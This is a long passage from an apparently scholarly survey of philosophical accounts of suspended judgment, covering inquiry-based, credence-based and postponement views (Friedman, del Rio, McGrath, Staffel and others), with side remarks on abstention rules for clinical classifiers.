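He adds the intention because of an example about a flight. Ada has no belief about whether her plane, due to leave in five minutes, will be late, and she says she is suspending judgment. She then hears an official announcement that the plane needs an hour of repairs, but she still forms no belief and still says she is suspending judgment. Ada's knowledge that she has no belief doesn't explain why this is a failure. Most of us know we have no belief about the height of the world's tallest tree, and knowing this puts us under no pressure to form one when we get the chance. An intention to reach a judgment would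 explain why Ada is wrong to ignore the announcement.

Masny presents the account as tentative and mentions a rival explanation. Perhaps anyone with an attitude to a proposition ought to have whichever attitude her evidence supports. If so, Ada is at fault whether or not she intended to judge, and the example no longer shows that an intention is part of suspending judgment.

The intention also creates a problem when a person thinks she can never answer the question. Masny holds that it is inappropriate to intend what one believes to be impossible, such as jumping across the English Channel. He therefore accepts that it is inappropriate to suspend judgment about a question one believes is unanswerable, and he counts this in favour of his account. Many self-described agnostics think the question of God's existence is unanswerable, so to most readers this implication will seem a weakness.

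### Wagner: committing to indecision

Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, starts from a more basic state, being undecided. A person is undecided about a question if she has taken it up at some point, still treats at least two answers as open and hasn't settled on any of them. She may have ruled out others, as when someone is sure that Jupiter isn't the smallest planet in the solar system but is undecided about which one is. Wagner holds that suspended judgment begins only when the person commits herself to her indecision.

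She illustrates the difference with two people asking what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has been reading rival theories online, and none has convinced him so far. Agnes, a theoretical physicist in her late seventies, has worked on the question for decades and concluded that science will never answer it. Neither has an answer, but Agnes treats her indecision as the outcome of her inquiry and has closed the question, while Uriah just has no opinion yet.

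A person can commit to indecision and keep inquiring. A juror may commit to staying undecided until all the witnesses have spoken, which Wagner calls precautionary suspension. In a hypothetical form of suspension, a person keeps a belief but inquires as if she were undecided about it. Wagner's example is a lay judge who must ignore an illegally obtained recording. He still believes what he heard, but he doesn't use it to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

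The distinction between Uriah and Agnes helps to describe some changes of mind. Suppose Agnes learns that a new theory has won over an old colleague who had long been as sceptical as she is. She doesn't know the details, so she still can't answer the question, but she may well give up her agnosticism and start investigating again. If suspended judgment were only the lack of an answer, her suspended judgment would not have changed. Raleigh's account has a similar difficulty, because Agnes believes both before and after the news that she can't yet tell.

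Guilielmo objects that people can suspend judgment without making commitments like these. Someone watching a coin spin in the air suspends judgment about whether it will land heads, but she doesn't seem to decide or commit to anything. Wagner can say that the spectator is merely undecided, but then her account excludes much of what people ordinarily call suspending judgment. The hypothetical form is also hard to fit to her definition. The lay judge isn't undecided about the recording, so he commits himself only to simulating indecision, not to indecision he really has.

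### Refraining, and suspending while believing

Freitag and Zinke (2026), in *Suspension and Scepticism*, challenge the assumption that suspending judgment requires a distinctive mental state. They argue that the sceptical tradition did without one. The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics set opposing arguments of equal weight against each other, and Descartes tried to doubt whatever he could. According to Freitag and Zinke, the goal of both methods is only to refrain from believing and disbelieving, given suitable cognitive preconditions, not to form a new attitude.

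Friedman cites the same two sources as forerunners of her own account. Sextus described the sceptics as still investigating, and Descartes suspended judgment as the first step of an inquiry. But a person can investigate a question while merely refraining from an answer, so the sceptics' continued investigation doesn't show that their suspension *consisted* in an inquiring attitude. Berkovski, in *Pyrrhonian neutrality*, doubts that the Pyrrhonian notion can be made to work, whether as refraining, deferring or agnosticism. The history therefore gives neither side much support. Freitag and Zinke still offer a serious candidate for an account with no positive attitude in it. It succeeds only if its preconditions exclude rocks and unconsidered questions without bringing an attitude back in. Guilielmo's completed examination is one way to specify them.

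Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, argues against a different assumption, that a person can't properly suspend judgment about something she believes. He borrows the term "acceptance" from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. To accept a proposition is to use it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not one believes it. For the purposes of a defence, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while having no opinion about whether he is. To suspend acceptance is to deliberately use neither the proposition nor its negation as a premise.

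In Flamini's main example, a detective named Jana believes that the politician Tex committed a murder, mostly because she hates him. She knows this is a poor basis for an investigation, so she presupposes neither his guilt nor his innocence and examines all the evidence. Tex's wife turns out to be the murderer. For most of the inquiry Jana believed that Tex was guilty, yet it is natural to say that she suspended judgment, and she was right to do so.

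Raleigh would insist that Jana failed to suspend judgment, since anyone who believes an answer has not suspended judgment about the question. Flamini responds that "suspension of judgment" is ambiguous. It can refer to a state of opinion, which Jana lacks, or to a decision about which premises to use, which she has made. This is plausible, but it means his account describes something other than the state of opinion, so it doesn't show that Raleigh or Masny is wrong about that state.

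### Three test cases

Agnes, who has given up on an unanswerable question, is a good test case for all of these accounts, and two other people are useful to compare with her. Richard, also from Wagner, believes that tonight's film starts at 8 pm but looks up the time to be safe. The third person, in an example adapted from Raleigh, is asked whether the number of hairs in his left nostril is odd or even, and shrugs because he doesn't care at all.

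| Account | Agnes gives up | Richard checks | The man shrugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | suspends, if she still has some interest in the answer | suspends while believing, or isn't genuinely inquiring | doesn't suspend |
| Raleigh | suspends | doesn't suspend | suspends, if he stays neutral because he can't tell |
| Masny | doesn't suspend, or does so inappropriately | doesn't suspend | doesn't suspend |
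| Wagner | suspends | suspends hypothetically | is at most undecided |
| Freitag and Zinke | suspends | doesn't suspend | depends on the preconditions |
| Flamini | suspends, if she keeps every answer out of some decision | suspends, if he doesn't rely on 8 pm while checking | doesn't suspend, unless he has something to decide |

Agnes is a very clear example of an agnostic, which counts heavily against Masny. Friedman's view can accommodate Agnes more easily. In 2017 she held that a team of detectives could properly remain in an inquiring state of mind after pursuing every line of inquiry they could think of. Raleigh objects that if openness to new evidence is enough for inquiring, then we are all inquiring into things we already know, since we should be open to new evidence about those too. Friedman's 2024 paper suggests a better test: whether the person cares, even mildly, what the answer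 is. Someone who knows when her train leaves may care about the time but has nothing left to find out, whereas Agnes may still wish she knew what came before the Big Bang. But this means Agnes can count as "inquiring" even though she has decided that further inquiry is pointless.

Richard's case is harder for Friedman. On her account, if he is genuinely inquiring, he is suspending judgment about the starting time while believing that it is 8 pm, a combination she regards as a defect. She could deny that he is genuinely inquiring, as she does with people who investigate what they already know. Neither verdict fits well with how sensible he is being. Raleigh points out that if a mistake would be bad enough, almost any amount of double-checking can be appropriate. The other accounts differ over whether to call Richard's check a kind of suspension, but they all allow that he keeps his belief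 and, for the moment, doesn't rely on it.

The example of the man who shrugs matters less than it appears to. Friedman places him in what she calls the null state, in which a person neither believes any answer nor suspends judgment. She argues that keeping a question in mind takes some effort, and that he has no reason to make it. If he wanted to keep track of a gap in his knowledge, he could just believe that he doesn't know. Raleigh might welcome that last remark, because he thinks suspending judgment involves roughly this kind of belief. Even so, he concedes that it may be plausible to deny that the man suspends judgment. Friedman doesn't think intuition can settle cases in which a person has no interest in the answer, because suspended judgment isn't a familiar enough part of everyday psychology.

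### What a thinker needs in order to suspend judgment

Friedman requires a thinker who suspends judgment to represent a question and have some interest in answering it, but not to have beliefs about herself. Raleigh requires a belief about her own evidence but no aim, so she can suspend judgment permanently. Masny requires more, because the thinker needs both a belief about her own beliefs and an intention. Wagner requires the thinker to have taken up a question with at least two open answers and then made a commitment, while someone who suspends judgment hypothetically must already hold a belief to set aside. Flamini requires only that the thinker is deciding something and can control which premises she uses; she need not be neutral in her opinions. Freitag and Zinke require nothing positive beyond their preconditions.

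The accounts also differ in how well they allow suspension to last between decisions. A thinker can keep a question on her agenda, or keep a belief, an intention or a commitment, while she is asleep or busy with something else. A lack of belief can last just as long. But unless examining a question leaves a trace, someone who examined it on Monday and merely lacks a belief about it on Thursday is in the same position as someone who never considered it. Guilielmo requires a causal link of this sort, though he describes ordinary suspension as fast and temporary. In Flamini's account, suspension lasts only while the thinker is deciding something in the relevant context.

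Review and exit conditions have less support. For Friedman and Masny, suspension naturally ends when the thinker finds the answer, and for Raleigh, the thinker should stop suspending judgment once she can tell what the answer is. None of them requires her to decide in advance when she will return to the question. Among the forms of suspension these writers describe, only Wagner's precautionary one includes a stated condition, in which the juror commits to staying undecided until the last witness has spoken.

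## Whether suspended judgment reduces to a degree of confidence

Some philosophers have hoped to explain suspended judgment in terms of credence alone. On their account, a person believes a proposition when her credence in it is high enough, disbelieves it when her credence is low enough, and suspends judgment when her credence is somewhere in between. If they are right, the lasting state that the held-judgment view describes is just a probability that falls short of a cutoff, and a system could suspend judgment on a question by storing a number.

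Reducing suspended judgment to a degree of confidence is attractive for three reasons. Brössel and Eder point out in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)* that philosophers already have precise standards for rational credence, which would carry over to suspended judgment. The reduction would also explain why nobody can believe something and suspend judgment about it at the same time, since one credence can't be both high and middling. And it wouldn't count rocks as agnostic, since they have no credences.

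The band of credences that counts as suspended judgment has to be wider than the single point 0.5. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) gives the example of a lottery with 501 winning tickets and 500 losing ones. A ticket holder's credence that she will win should be about 0.5005, but she should still suspend judgment about whether she will.

### Friedman's conjunctions and disjunctions

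In 2013 Friedman, whose later work ties suspended judgment to inquiry, argued that no ordinary band is wide enough. In her example, someone who knows nothing about the shapes of snowflakes looks at a drawing and has to decide whether each of several snowflakes from around the world matches it. The argument has four premises:

1. If a person has no evidence for or against an ordinary proposition, she may suspend judgment about it.
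2. A person can lack evidence about each of many independent propositions, and also about whether all of them are true and whether at least one is.
3. On the reduction, suspending judgment about a proposition means having a credence in the middle band.
4. Rational credences obey the laws of probability.

The first two premises imply that she may suspend judgment about each snowflake, about whether they all match (a conjunction) and about whether at least one does (a disjunction). The third implies that her credences in all of these propositions would have to lie in the band. The fourth rules this out once there are enough snowflakes.

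Suppose that suspending judgment on a proposition is just having a credence in it between 0.2 and 0.8, and that a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of three independent propositions. Their credence that all three are true must be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and their credence that at least one is true must be 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Both are outside the band, so the reduction implies that the person disbelieves the first claim and believes the second, although they have no evidence about either. A wider band has the same problem with more propositions. A band from 0.01 to 0.99 fails at seven, where the two credences are about 0.008 and 0.992. The only band that never fails contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1.

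Several philosophers, including Raleigh, have endorsed this argument, but its second premise is weaker than it looks. Propositions are independent for a person if learning the truth about one wouldn't change her credence in the others. Tosses of a fair coin are independent, but few people would suspend judgment about whether a hundred tosses will all land heads. The argument therefore needs propositions that are both independent and mysterious, but mysterious propositions tend not to be independent.

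Del Rio's urn example, which replaces the snowflakes, shows why. We know only that the urn contains at least one marble and that every marble in it is red or blue. Suppose there are three marbles, and a person divides her credence equally among three hypotheses about how someone filled the urn.

| Idea about the urn | A given marble is blue | All three are blue | At least one is blue |
|---|---|---|---|
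| Every marble is blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every marble is red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin decided each colour | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Her overall credence | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Her overall credences all stay between 0.2 and 0.8. With a hundred marbles, her credences in the conjunction and the disjunction would still be about 0.33 and 0.67. They stay in that range because she doesn't treat the marbles' colours as independent. If the first marble is blue, her credence that the second is blue rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Treating the colours as independent seems a poor way to learn about an urn, because someone who did so could see ninety-nine blue marbles and still have a credence of 0.5 that the last was blue.

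Friedman could avoid this difficulty by choosing unrelated propositions, such as one about a snowflake, one about a factory and one about a stranger's middle name. But it is much less obvious that a person may suspend judgment about whether fifty unrelated propositions are all true. The argument works against anyone who thinks this is permissible, and most of the later debate assumes its conclusion.

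### The retreat to anything short of certainty

A defender of the reduction can accept the conclusion and count every credence strictly between 0 and 1 as suspended judgment. Belief is then a credence of 1, and disbelief is a credence of 0.

Friedman tried to rule out this fallback with an argument about the exact length of a table. There are uncountably many possible lengths, and nobody can give every one a positive credence without the total exceeding 1. So even a thinker with no evidence about the table must have a credence of 0 in some exact lengths. But because she has no evidence, she may suspend judgment about each of those lengths too. If that is possible, suspended judgment can't always be a credence above 0.

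Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, finds the conclusion suspicious because it is hard to see how anyone could properly be certain that a table isn't two metres long while suspending judgment about whether it is. He finds two faults in the argument. The first is that suspending judgment is permitted for one reason and a credence of 0 is required for another. Someone who lacks evidence about the table's length may suspend judgment about any particular length, and may also have a positive credence in it. She must give that length a credence of 0 only if her credences in other lengths already add up to 1.

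His other objection is that people can lack evidence in different ways. Philo, who has a ticket but no idea what it is for, may clearly suspend judgment about whether it will win. But the argument requires someone like Sophie, who has a ticket in a lottery that she knows has uncountably many tickets and one winner. She knows so much about the possibilities that she must be maximally confident of losing, and it no longer seems obvious that she may suspend judgment. Both objections are convincing, so Friedman's argument does not defeat the retreat.

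The position still has unwelcome consequences. A doctor with a credence of 0.999 that a lesion is benign would be suspending judgment about it. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, a credence of 1 can never fall, so no one could rationally give up a belief in response to new evidence. Del Rio adds that the position conflicts with the Principal Principle, David Lewis's principle that a person's credence should match any objective chance she knows. In a raffle with a million tickets and one winner, her credence that a given ticket will lose should be 0.999999, so she couldn't rationally believe that it will lose.

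Some philosophers think nobody should believe such a thing on statistics alone. But the same problem arises for ordinary predictions, such as the prediction that a computer will stay on its desk for the next second. On several interpretations of quantum mechanics, the chance of this is slightly less than 1, so anyone who gives those interpretations any credence can't be certain that the computer will stay there.

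The retreat also abandons the reasons for introducing credences. People are more confident of some beliefs than others, and new evidence can make them more confident of something they already believe. An author can believe every claim in her book while believing that it contains a mistake. None of this makes sense if every belief has a credence of 1. Stranger still, a classifier whose probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1 would count as suspending judgment about every photograph, including those it labels.

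### Ranges in place of numbers

Another way to save the reduction is to allow imprecise credences, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Philosophers usually model a person's imprecise credences with a set of probability functions, each of which assigns credences completely and coherently. The person's opinions are those that all the functions share. If the functions between them assign rain every value from 0.25 to 0.75 and no others, her credence in rain is that range.

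In *The Rational Mind* (reviewed in Friedman 2022, *Committed Neutrality in the Rational Mind*), Scott Sturgeon argues that suspended judgment is a sufficiently wide range of confidence, not a single middling value. His example is the proposition that there is a foul-smelling vinegar factory in Slough. Most people have no idea whether there is one and suspend judgment, but nothing in their evidence would justify a credence of exactly 0.5 over one of 0.47.

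On his account, a range from *l* to *u* combines attraction to the proposition (*l*), repulsion from it (1 − *u*) and neutrality (*u* − *l*). Friedman takes him to mean that a person suspends judgment when neutrality is the largest of the three. A range from 0.2 to 0.7 qualifies, because its neutrality is 0.5, while attraction is 0.2 and repulsion 0.3. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 does not, because its neutrality is only 0.2, and neither does a credence of 0.5, which has no neutrality.

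It follows that matching one's credence to the known chance that a fair coin will land heads can't amount to suspending judgment about it. Friedman finds this unacceptable, since a religious agnostic who was persuaded that the chance of her god's existing was exactly 50% wouldn't become any less agnostic. Sturgeon responds that a person who is 50% sure of rain has taken a stand in every possibility she considers, for rain in half and against it in the rest. Friedman replies that treating both outcomes as live possibilities is a good way to represent reserve. She seems right, because the width of a range reflects how little the evidence does to fix a credence, and a person with plenty of evidence can still be neutral.

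Del Rio argues that, more generally, using ranges of credence doesn't save the reduction either. To suspend judgment about whether all the marbles in the urn are blue, however many there are, a person needs a range that extends down towards 0. A range that stopped at 0.0001 would exclude any credence function that treats fourteen marbles as independent and gives each a 0.5 chance of being blue. A credence account must therefore either count ranges that reach 0 or 1 as suspended judgment or exclude them, and both options cause problems.

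| What the account holds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Every belief is a credence of 1 | It has all the costs of the retreat |
| Some beliefs are below 1, and ranges reaching 0 or 1 count as suspended judgment | A person can't be more confident of what she believes than of what she suspends judgment about |
| Some beliefs are below 1, and such ranges don't count | A person can't suspend judgment about whether every marble is blue |

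When a person's confidence is represented by a set of probability functions, the usual rule is that she is more confident of one thing than of another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9999 that the book on her desk will still be there in a second, and suspends judgment about whether the urn contains a blue marble, so that her probabilities for it range from 0 to 1. Some of her functions give the blue marble a probability of 0.99999, so the rule implies that she isn't more confident about the book, though she obviously should be.

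A related problem arises when she has no idea whether either of two propositions is true. The claim that both are true and the claim that at least one is true might each get the full range, but she would much rather bet on the second claim. Defenders of ranges can fix this by leaving out the endpoints 0 and 1, or by requiring only that some functions rank the second claim higher and none rank the first higher. Neither repair helps with the book, because many functions still rank the blue marble higher. Del Rio accepts that somebody may find a better rule for comparisons.

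The urn example is a stronger objection to ranges than to single numbers. A person with one probability function has good reason to treat the colours as related. But a range comes from a set of functions, which is supposed to include every function that her evidence leaves open. Del Rio suggests that if she has no evidence about how the colours are related, the set should include some functions on which they are independent.

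### The coin and the urn

A person can have a credence of 0.5 both that a fair coin will land heads and that a marble drawn from an unfamiliar urn will be blue, but on very different amounts of evidence. She knows a great deal about the coin, all of which supports 0.5, and almost nothing about the urn. Her two credences therefore respond differently to new evidence. If she starts by treating every proportion of blue marbles as equally likely, and then draws ten blue marbles in a row, replacing each one, her credence that the next will be blue rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. If she sees a coin she knows to be fair land heads ten times in a row, her credence in heads stays at 0.5.

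Brössel and Eder also treat the coin and the urn differently over long series. They hold that we believe a fair coin will land heads at least once in a hundred tosses, but suspend judgment about whether any marble drawn from the urn will be blue. They allow that a person may have the same overall credence in both.

So a person's credence in a proposition doesn't by itself settle whether she suspends judgment about it. But her other credences differ between the two cases, including her credence that the next marble will be blue if the first ten are. The contrast therefore counts against reducing suspended judgment to one number, but it leaves open a reduction to her whole pattern of credences.

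The same difference can arise in the clinic. A classifier might give a 0.5 probability of cancer both to a sharp photograph of a type of lesion that was malignant in half of thousands of recorded cases and to a photograph too dark to make out. If the clinic has to decide immediately and the probabilities are sound, each option has the same expected loss in both cases. But a better photograph would probably help only in the second case.

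### Replies on behalf of credence

Some defenders of the reduction let the band of confidence that counts as suspended judgment depend on context. This answers Friedman's argument only if considering the conjunction puts a person in a different context from considering its parts, and a person can consider them together. Sturgeon and Alan Hájek both let the thresholds for belief vary, but they treat the full range from 0 to 1 as suspended judgment in every context, so del Rio can repeat his argument about the book in any context where some beliefs fall below 1. Del Rio doesn't claim to have refuted every version of the reduction.

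Daniel Greco defends the view that belief is a credence of 1 by making credence depend on what it is used for. For the purpose of going to lunch, he is certain that his computer shows the right time. If someone offered him a penny to bet his life on it, his credence for that purpose would be below 1, and he would suspend judgment. Del Rio replies that he would refuse the bet and still believe that it was 5:26 pm. This reply is persuasive about belief, since a threat to a person's life is no evidence about the time. But Greco's example is right about what to do, because a worse penalty for error should make anyone more reluctant to act on an answer.

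A more radical reply is to drop belief, disbelief and suspended judgment and describe people by their credences alone. Richard Jeffrey called this position radical probabilism. Friedman's premises concern the dropped attitudes, so they no longer apply, and del Rio's three problems disappear because each depends on matching credences to beliefs. Del Rio accepts that this reply is open to anyone who doesn't mind losing the traditional attitudes. The loss is considerable if the aim is to understand agnostics, who certainly seem to have something in common that other people lack, but an engineer deciding when a classifier should answer may not need those attitudes.

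Brössel and Eder keep the attitudes and add a second layer of credence. On their account, a person has several strategies for reasoning from her evidence and gives each a weight according to its track record, much as a layperson might weigh the advice of several experts. Her overall credence is the weighted average. She believes a proposition if every strategy with a positive weight gives it a high credence. They then distinguish two kinds of suspended judgment:

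- In *strong* suspension, every strategy with a positive weight gives the proposition a middling credence, as with a fair coin.
- In *weak* suspension, some of these strategies give it a high credence and others a low one, as with the urn.

The three ideas about the urn can serve as strategies with equal weights. They give credences of 1, 0 and 0.125 that all three marbles are blue, so the person weakly suspends judgment about that proposition. She also weakly suspends judgment about whether at least one is blue, and the result holds for any larger number of marbles. Her overall credence is 0.375 in the first proposition and 0.625 in the second, which preserves their obvious ranking. A person may also weakly suspend judgment about an unproved mathematical conjecture, with an overall credence of 0.5 in it, while knowing that the right credence is either 0 or 1.

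This is the most promising of the replies, but it gives up the simple reduction, because what a person believes depends on the agreement among her strategies as well as on her overall credence. It also requires Brössel and Eder to reject the principle that a person who believes one claim also believes any claim she is more confident of. A single outlying strategy can have an implausibly large effect. Suppose a doctor gives 99% of the weight to strategies that assign a credence of 0.99 to a lesion being benign, and 1% to a strategy that assigns 0.1. Her overall credence is about 0.98, but she counts as suspending judgment. Brössel and Eder could say that a strategy with a poor record should lose all its weight, though they leave the formal rules for assigning weights to other work.

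### A cutoff without a theory of belief

All these arguments concern the claim that suspending judgment is identical to having a certain credence. Chow's rule does not depend on that claim, because it selects whichever output has the lowest expected loss and can do so whether or not the system believes anything.

A clinical version of the example with three independent propositions shows the difference. Suppose a clinic's classifier gives each of three unrelated patients a 0.5 probability of cancer. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0.2 for a referral, the cutoff is 0.8, so the system refers all three. Now suppose somebody asks it whether all three have cancer, with the same losses. The probability is 0.125, so the system should answer "no", because the expected loss of 0.125 is less than the 0.2 for abstaining. Even if a person in its position could still suspend judgment about the conjunction,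 as a philosopher may insist, abstaining would have a higher expected loss.

Cutoffs also define belief poorly in cases where they produce good decisions. When missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a system can be right to abstain at a 94% probability of "benign" and to answer at a 51% probability of "malignant". Nobody would infer that it is agnostic about the benign case but believes the malignant one. Conversely, Brössel and Eder's doctor suspends judgment about a lesion that she should treat as benign, since her expected loss from doing so is only about 0.02.

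Defenders of the cutoff view therefore can't dismiss the held-judgment view by claiming that suspended judgment is just a middling probability, because that claim is at best seriously doubtful. But even if suspended judgment is a further state of mind, it doesn't follow that a machine needs that state to abstain at the right times.

Ranges are a bigger problem for the decision rule, because a range may not determine which option has the lower expected loss. If the probability of cancer lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.25, the expected loss of calling the lesion benign lies in the same range, and the loss from a referral is 0.2. A clinic that guards against the worst case would refer the patient, while one that uses the midpoint of 0.15 would not. The clinics disagree about when to abstain, but both decide using only probabilities and losses.

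## Putting off a judgment until conditions are met

A credence measures how confident a person is now. It doesn't reflect that a decisive test result will arrive on Thursday, which seems an excellent reason not to make up one's mind on Monday. In *Being Neutral*, McGrath bases an account of suspended judgment on reasons like this one, and argues that to suspend judgment on a question is to put off judging it.

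### The patient and the insurance plans

McGrath borrows his first case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. A patient has had suspicious spots on her skin several times, and the tests have always come back negative. Now she has new spots, and her history gives her good but not conclusive reason to think they are benign too. Her doctor orders a routine test that will give a definitive result in a few days, and it seems reasonable for her to suspend judgment until then.

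The second case adapts an example from Joseph Raz. Someone has to work out which of two insurance plans is the better deal. It is midnight, she is tired, and she knows she judges such subtle matters less well in this state. She doesn't need an answer until tomorrow evening and will have time to think during the day. She too has good reason to suspend judgment, even if she learns nothing new about the plans overnight.

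Both cases challenge a view McGrath calls traditionalism, which holds that only a person's present evidence, and her grasp of what it supports, can justify her in believing something, disbelieving it or being neutral about it. But a test due on Thursday is not evidence today about whether the spots are benign, and a good night's sleep is not evidence about insurance. If these facts justify suspending judgment, and suspending judgment is the neutral attitude, traditionalism is false.

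A traditionalist might reply that the test isn't the patient's reason for suspending judgment in the first case. If her evidence is good enough for belief, she ought to believe that the spots are benign. If it isn't, its weakness is her reason for suspending judgment. McGrath rejects both halves. Evidence can be good enough to permit a belief without requiring it, especially when it only just suffices. And weak evidence alone gives nobody a reason to put a question off, because a person who doesn't care about the answer can drop the question. His second point is convincing, because weak evidence might explain why the patient has no belief on Monday, but only the test explains why she plans to come back to the question on Thursday. The first point is more controversial, since some philosophers think sufficient evidence does require belief.

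### What putting off involves

On McGrath's account, a person suspends judgment on a question if she refrains from forming a belief about it because she aims to form one later, or when and only when certain conditions hold. She must not yet believe that those conditions hold. Similarly, a child who saves her cake for later leaves it uneaten because she aims to eat it later.

The conditions can be almost anything. Many concern evidence or competence, such as hearing the other side of a story or getting rid of a bias, but a cult member might put off a judgment until the leader approves.

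On McGrath's account, the aim of judging can be conditional, like a contingency plan, whereas Masny requires an outright intention to judge. Agnes, the physicist who thinks science will never discover what came before the Big Bang, can't sensibly intend to answer that question. But she can plan to answer it if decisive evidence ever turns up, so she can still count as suspending judgment for McGrath. If she has no such plan, his account implies that she is agnostic but isn't suspending judgment.

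McGrath, in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, also separates the act of suspending judgment from the state that follows it. Suppose that at noon someone suspends judgment about the cause of an oil spill until she hears the FBI's report the next day. Her act at noon puts her into a state that disposes her not to judge the matter, and the function of that state is to last until she hears the report. It wouldn't be enough if she merely happened not to judge the matter for that long. Nor would it be enough to take a pill that made her unable to judge it, because the pill would then be keeping the question open.

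### Refraining, inquiring and being agnostic

McGrath distinguishes putting off a judgment from three other conditions that philosophers often run together with it. Each responds to different reasons.

| Condition | What it involves | A typical reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending judgment | Not judging now, because one aims to judge later or once a condition holds | Better evidence will arrive tomorrow |
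| Refraining from judgment | Intentionally not judging | One has a bias that one will never overcome |
| Inquiring | Aiming to know the answer | The answer is valuable and easy to find |
| Being agnostic | Having too little confidence for belief and too much for disbelief | The present evidence is evenly balanced |

Anyone who suspends judgment also refrains from judging, but a person can refrain without putting the judgment off. For example, a man who is asked about something that doesn't interest him may think for a moment, realise that he doesn't know, and stop there with no plan to return to the question.

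Inquiring and suspending judgment can also each occur without the other. A baseball umpire who is trying to decide at once whether a pitch was a strike is inquiring, but he isn't putting off his decision. Friedman, who equates the two, seems committed to saying that the umpire suspends judgment until he makes the call. Conversely, a researcher who sees almost no chance of progress on a question may stop inquiring into it but still plan to judge it if her prospects improve.

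McGrath distinguishes agnosticism from suspending judgment. She imagines that the only evidence on whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture is a document that an official is about to destroy. The document makes the allegation about 50% likely, which is a reason to be agnostic. But the evidence will never get better, so there is no point in putting the judgment off. McGrath also thinks a person could suspend judgment without being agnostic. For example, a juror told by the judge to wait for all the evidence might put the question of guilt so firmly out of her mind that she has no degree of confidence about it.

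With these distinctions, McGrath can keep traditionalism for belief, disbelief and agnosticism. The patient's present evidence determines how confident she should be that the spots are benign, while the coming test bears on whether she should put off her judgment. The drawback is that suspending judgment no longer counts as an attitude of the same kind as belief.

### Whether to judge now, and what to judge

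Waiting can still seem to conflict with following the evidence. Suppose that someone's evidence is strong enough that she ought to believe a claim, but she knows that an oracle with a perfect record will tell her the answer if she waits. If she badly wants to avoid believing something she doesn't know, it seems that she ought to wait. She can't do both. McGrath (2021), in *Epistemic Norms for Waiting (and Suspension)*, removes the conflict by splitting the decision into two stages. A person ought to form a particular belief now if and only if:

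1. she ought to go ahead and try to settle the question now; and
2. given that she goes ahead now, that belief is the one she ought to form.

He illustrates this with another insurance decision. An employee has read part of the information about two plans, and plan A looks clearly better. She has a few days left to decide and more relevant material to read. If she chooses now, she ought to choose A, but it doesn't follow that she ought to choose A now, because she ought not to choose yet. In the same way, a man who is going to commit a murder ought to do it gently, but it doesn't follow that he ought to murder anyone gently.

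The first stage depends on what waiting would achieve, and the second on evidence about the answer. McGrath measures what waiting would achieve against the goal of forming a belief as soon as it would be knowledge, but not before. People can weight the two parts of that goal differently. Someone who mostly wants to avoid missing out on knowledge may have good reason to form a belief even if there is only a small chance it would be knowledge, while someone who mostly wants to avoid unfounded beliefs should wait longer. The goal can also have a deadline, such as the end of an enrolment period.

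Under Chow's rule, a system selects the most probable answer and gives it only if its probability meets a fixed cutoff, so both stages use the same number. The patient's upcoming test changes neither that number nor the cutoff.

### Attitudes formed in the middle of reasoning

Staffel (2024), in *Suspension in Inquiry*, accepts McGrath's distinction between agnosticism and postponement but argues that it misses some cases. The distinction works well for her first example, in which Detective Fletcher knows many facts about a murder but not who did it, and expects DNA results tomorrow that will probably be decisive. Fletcher is justified in being agnostic because her evidence is inconclusive, and in putting off a judgment because the DNA results are coming.

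Staffel then changes one detail, so that Fletcher's evidence already points to the gardener. Fletcher would realize this after another couple of hours' thought, but she has decided to stop thinking about it until the DNA results arrive. Waiting is still reasonable, and her middling confidence seems reasonable too. Traditionalism can't explain why her confidence seems reasonable, because her evidence as a whole supports high confidence that the gardener did it. The pending results don't explain it either, since the same middling confidence would seem just as reasonable if no results were coming and she were still thinking the case through.

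Fletcher's confidence isn't justified just because she hasn't yet seen what her evidence shows. If it were, the same excuse would work for another detective, Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion although he has further evidence that undermines it. His failure to see the importance of that evidence doesn't justify his belief.

Staffel's solution is to distinguish *transitional* attitudes, which people form at the start of their reasoning or during it, from *terminal* attitudes, which conclude it. Tupper's belief is terminal, so it has to fit all of his evidence. Fletcher's agnosticism is transitional, so it has to fit only the evidence she has considered so far and the way she has considered it, provided that her method is suitable, which astrology, for example, would not be for solving a murder.

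Transitional and terminal attitudes also behave differently. Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* describes Una, a logic student who has to say in an exam whether a formula is a tautology (true in every possible case). She starts out 50% confident that it is, and a truth table raises her confidence to 80%. She begins a proof to check, runs out of time and writes "tautology". People generally avoid acting on transitional attitudes unless something forces them to, as the exam forced Una. Terminal attitudes are more stable and usually change only when the person gets new information or begins to doubt her reasoning.

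McCain (2023) gives a simpler response in *Evidentialism, Judgment, and Suspension*, where he discusses a similar case from Ernest Sosa. On his view, someone who is still working through her evidence should put off judging and take no attitude to the answer, so she has no middling confidence to justify. This fits the juror who has put the question out of her mind, but it fits Fletcher less well, because a detective halfway through a case usually finds some suspects more likely than others, and we can ask whether she is right to.

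Staffel also considers the view that reasoning itself produces new evidence. On this view, Fletcher's evidence does not support the gardener's guilt until she makes the connection. This leads to an endless regress if a justified belief must fit all of a person's evidence, she must see that her evidence supports it, and seeing this gives her another piece of evidence. Each time she sees that her evidence supports the belief, she gains more evidence and must then see that the larger body of evidence supports it too. Staffel stops the regress by denying that such insights add to the evidence, but this also removes the proposed explanation of Fletcher's case. A drawback of her own solution is that it requires two standards of justification where traditionalism requires one.

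### Review and exit conditions

McGrath's account supplies a basis for the held-judgment view's reasons, review conditions and exit conditions. It also gives an abstention a content, which is the question. McGrath speaks only of conditions for judging and does not divide them into review and exit conditions.

| | The patient | The tired insurance chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the spots benign? | Which plan is the better deal? |
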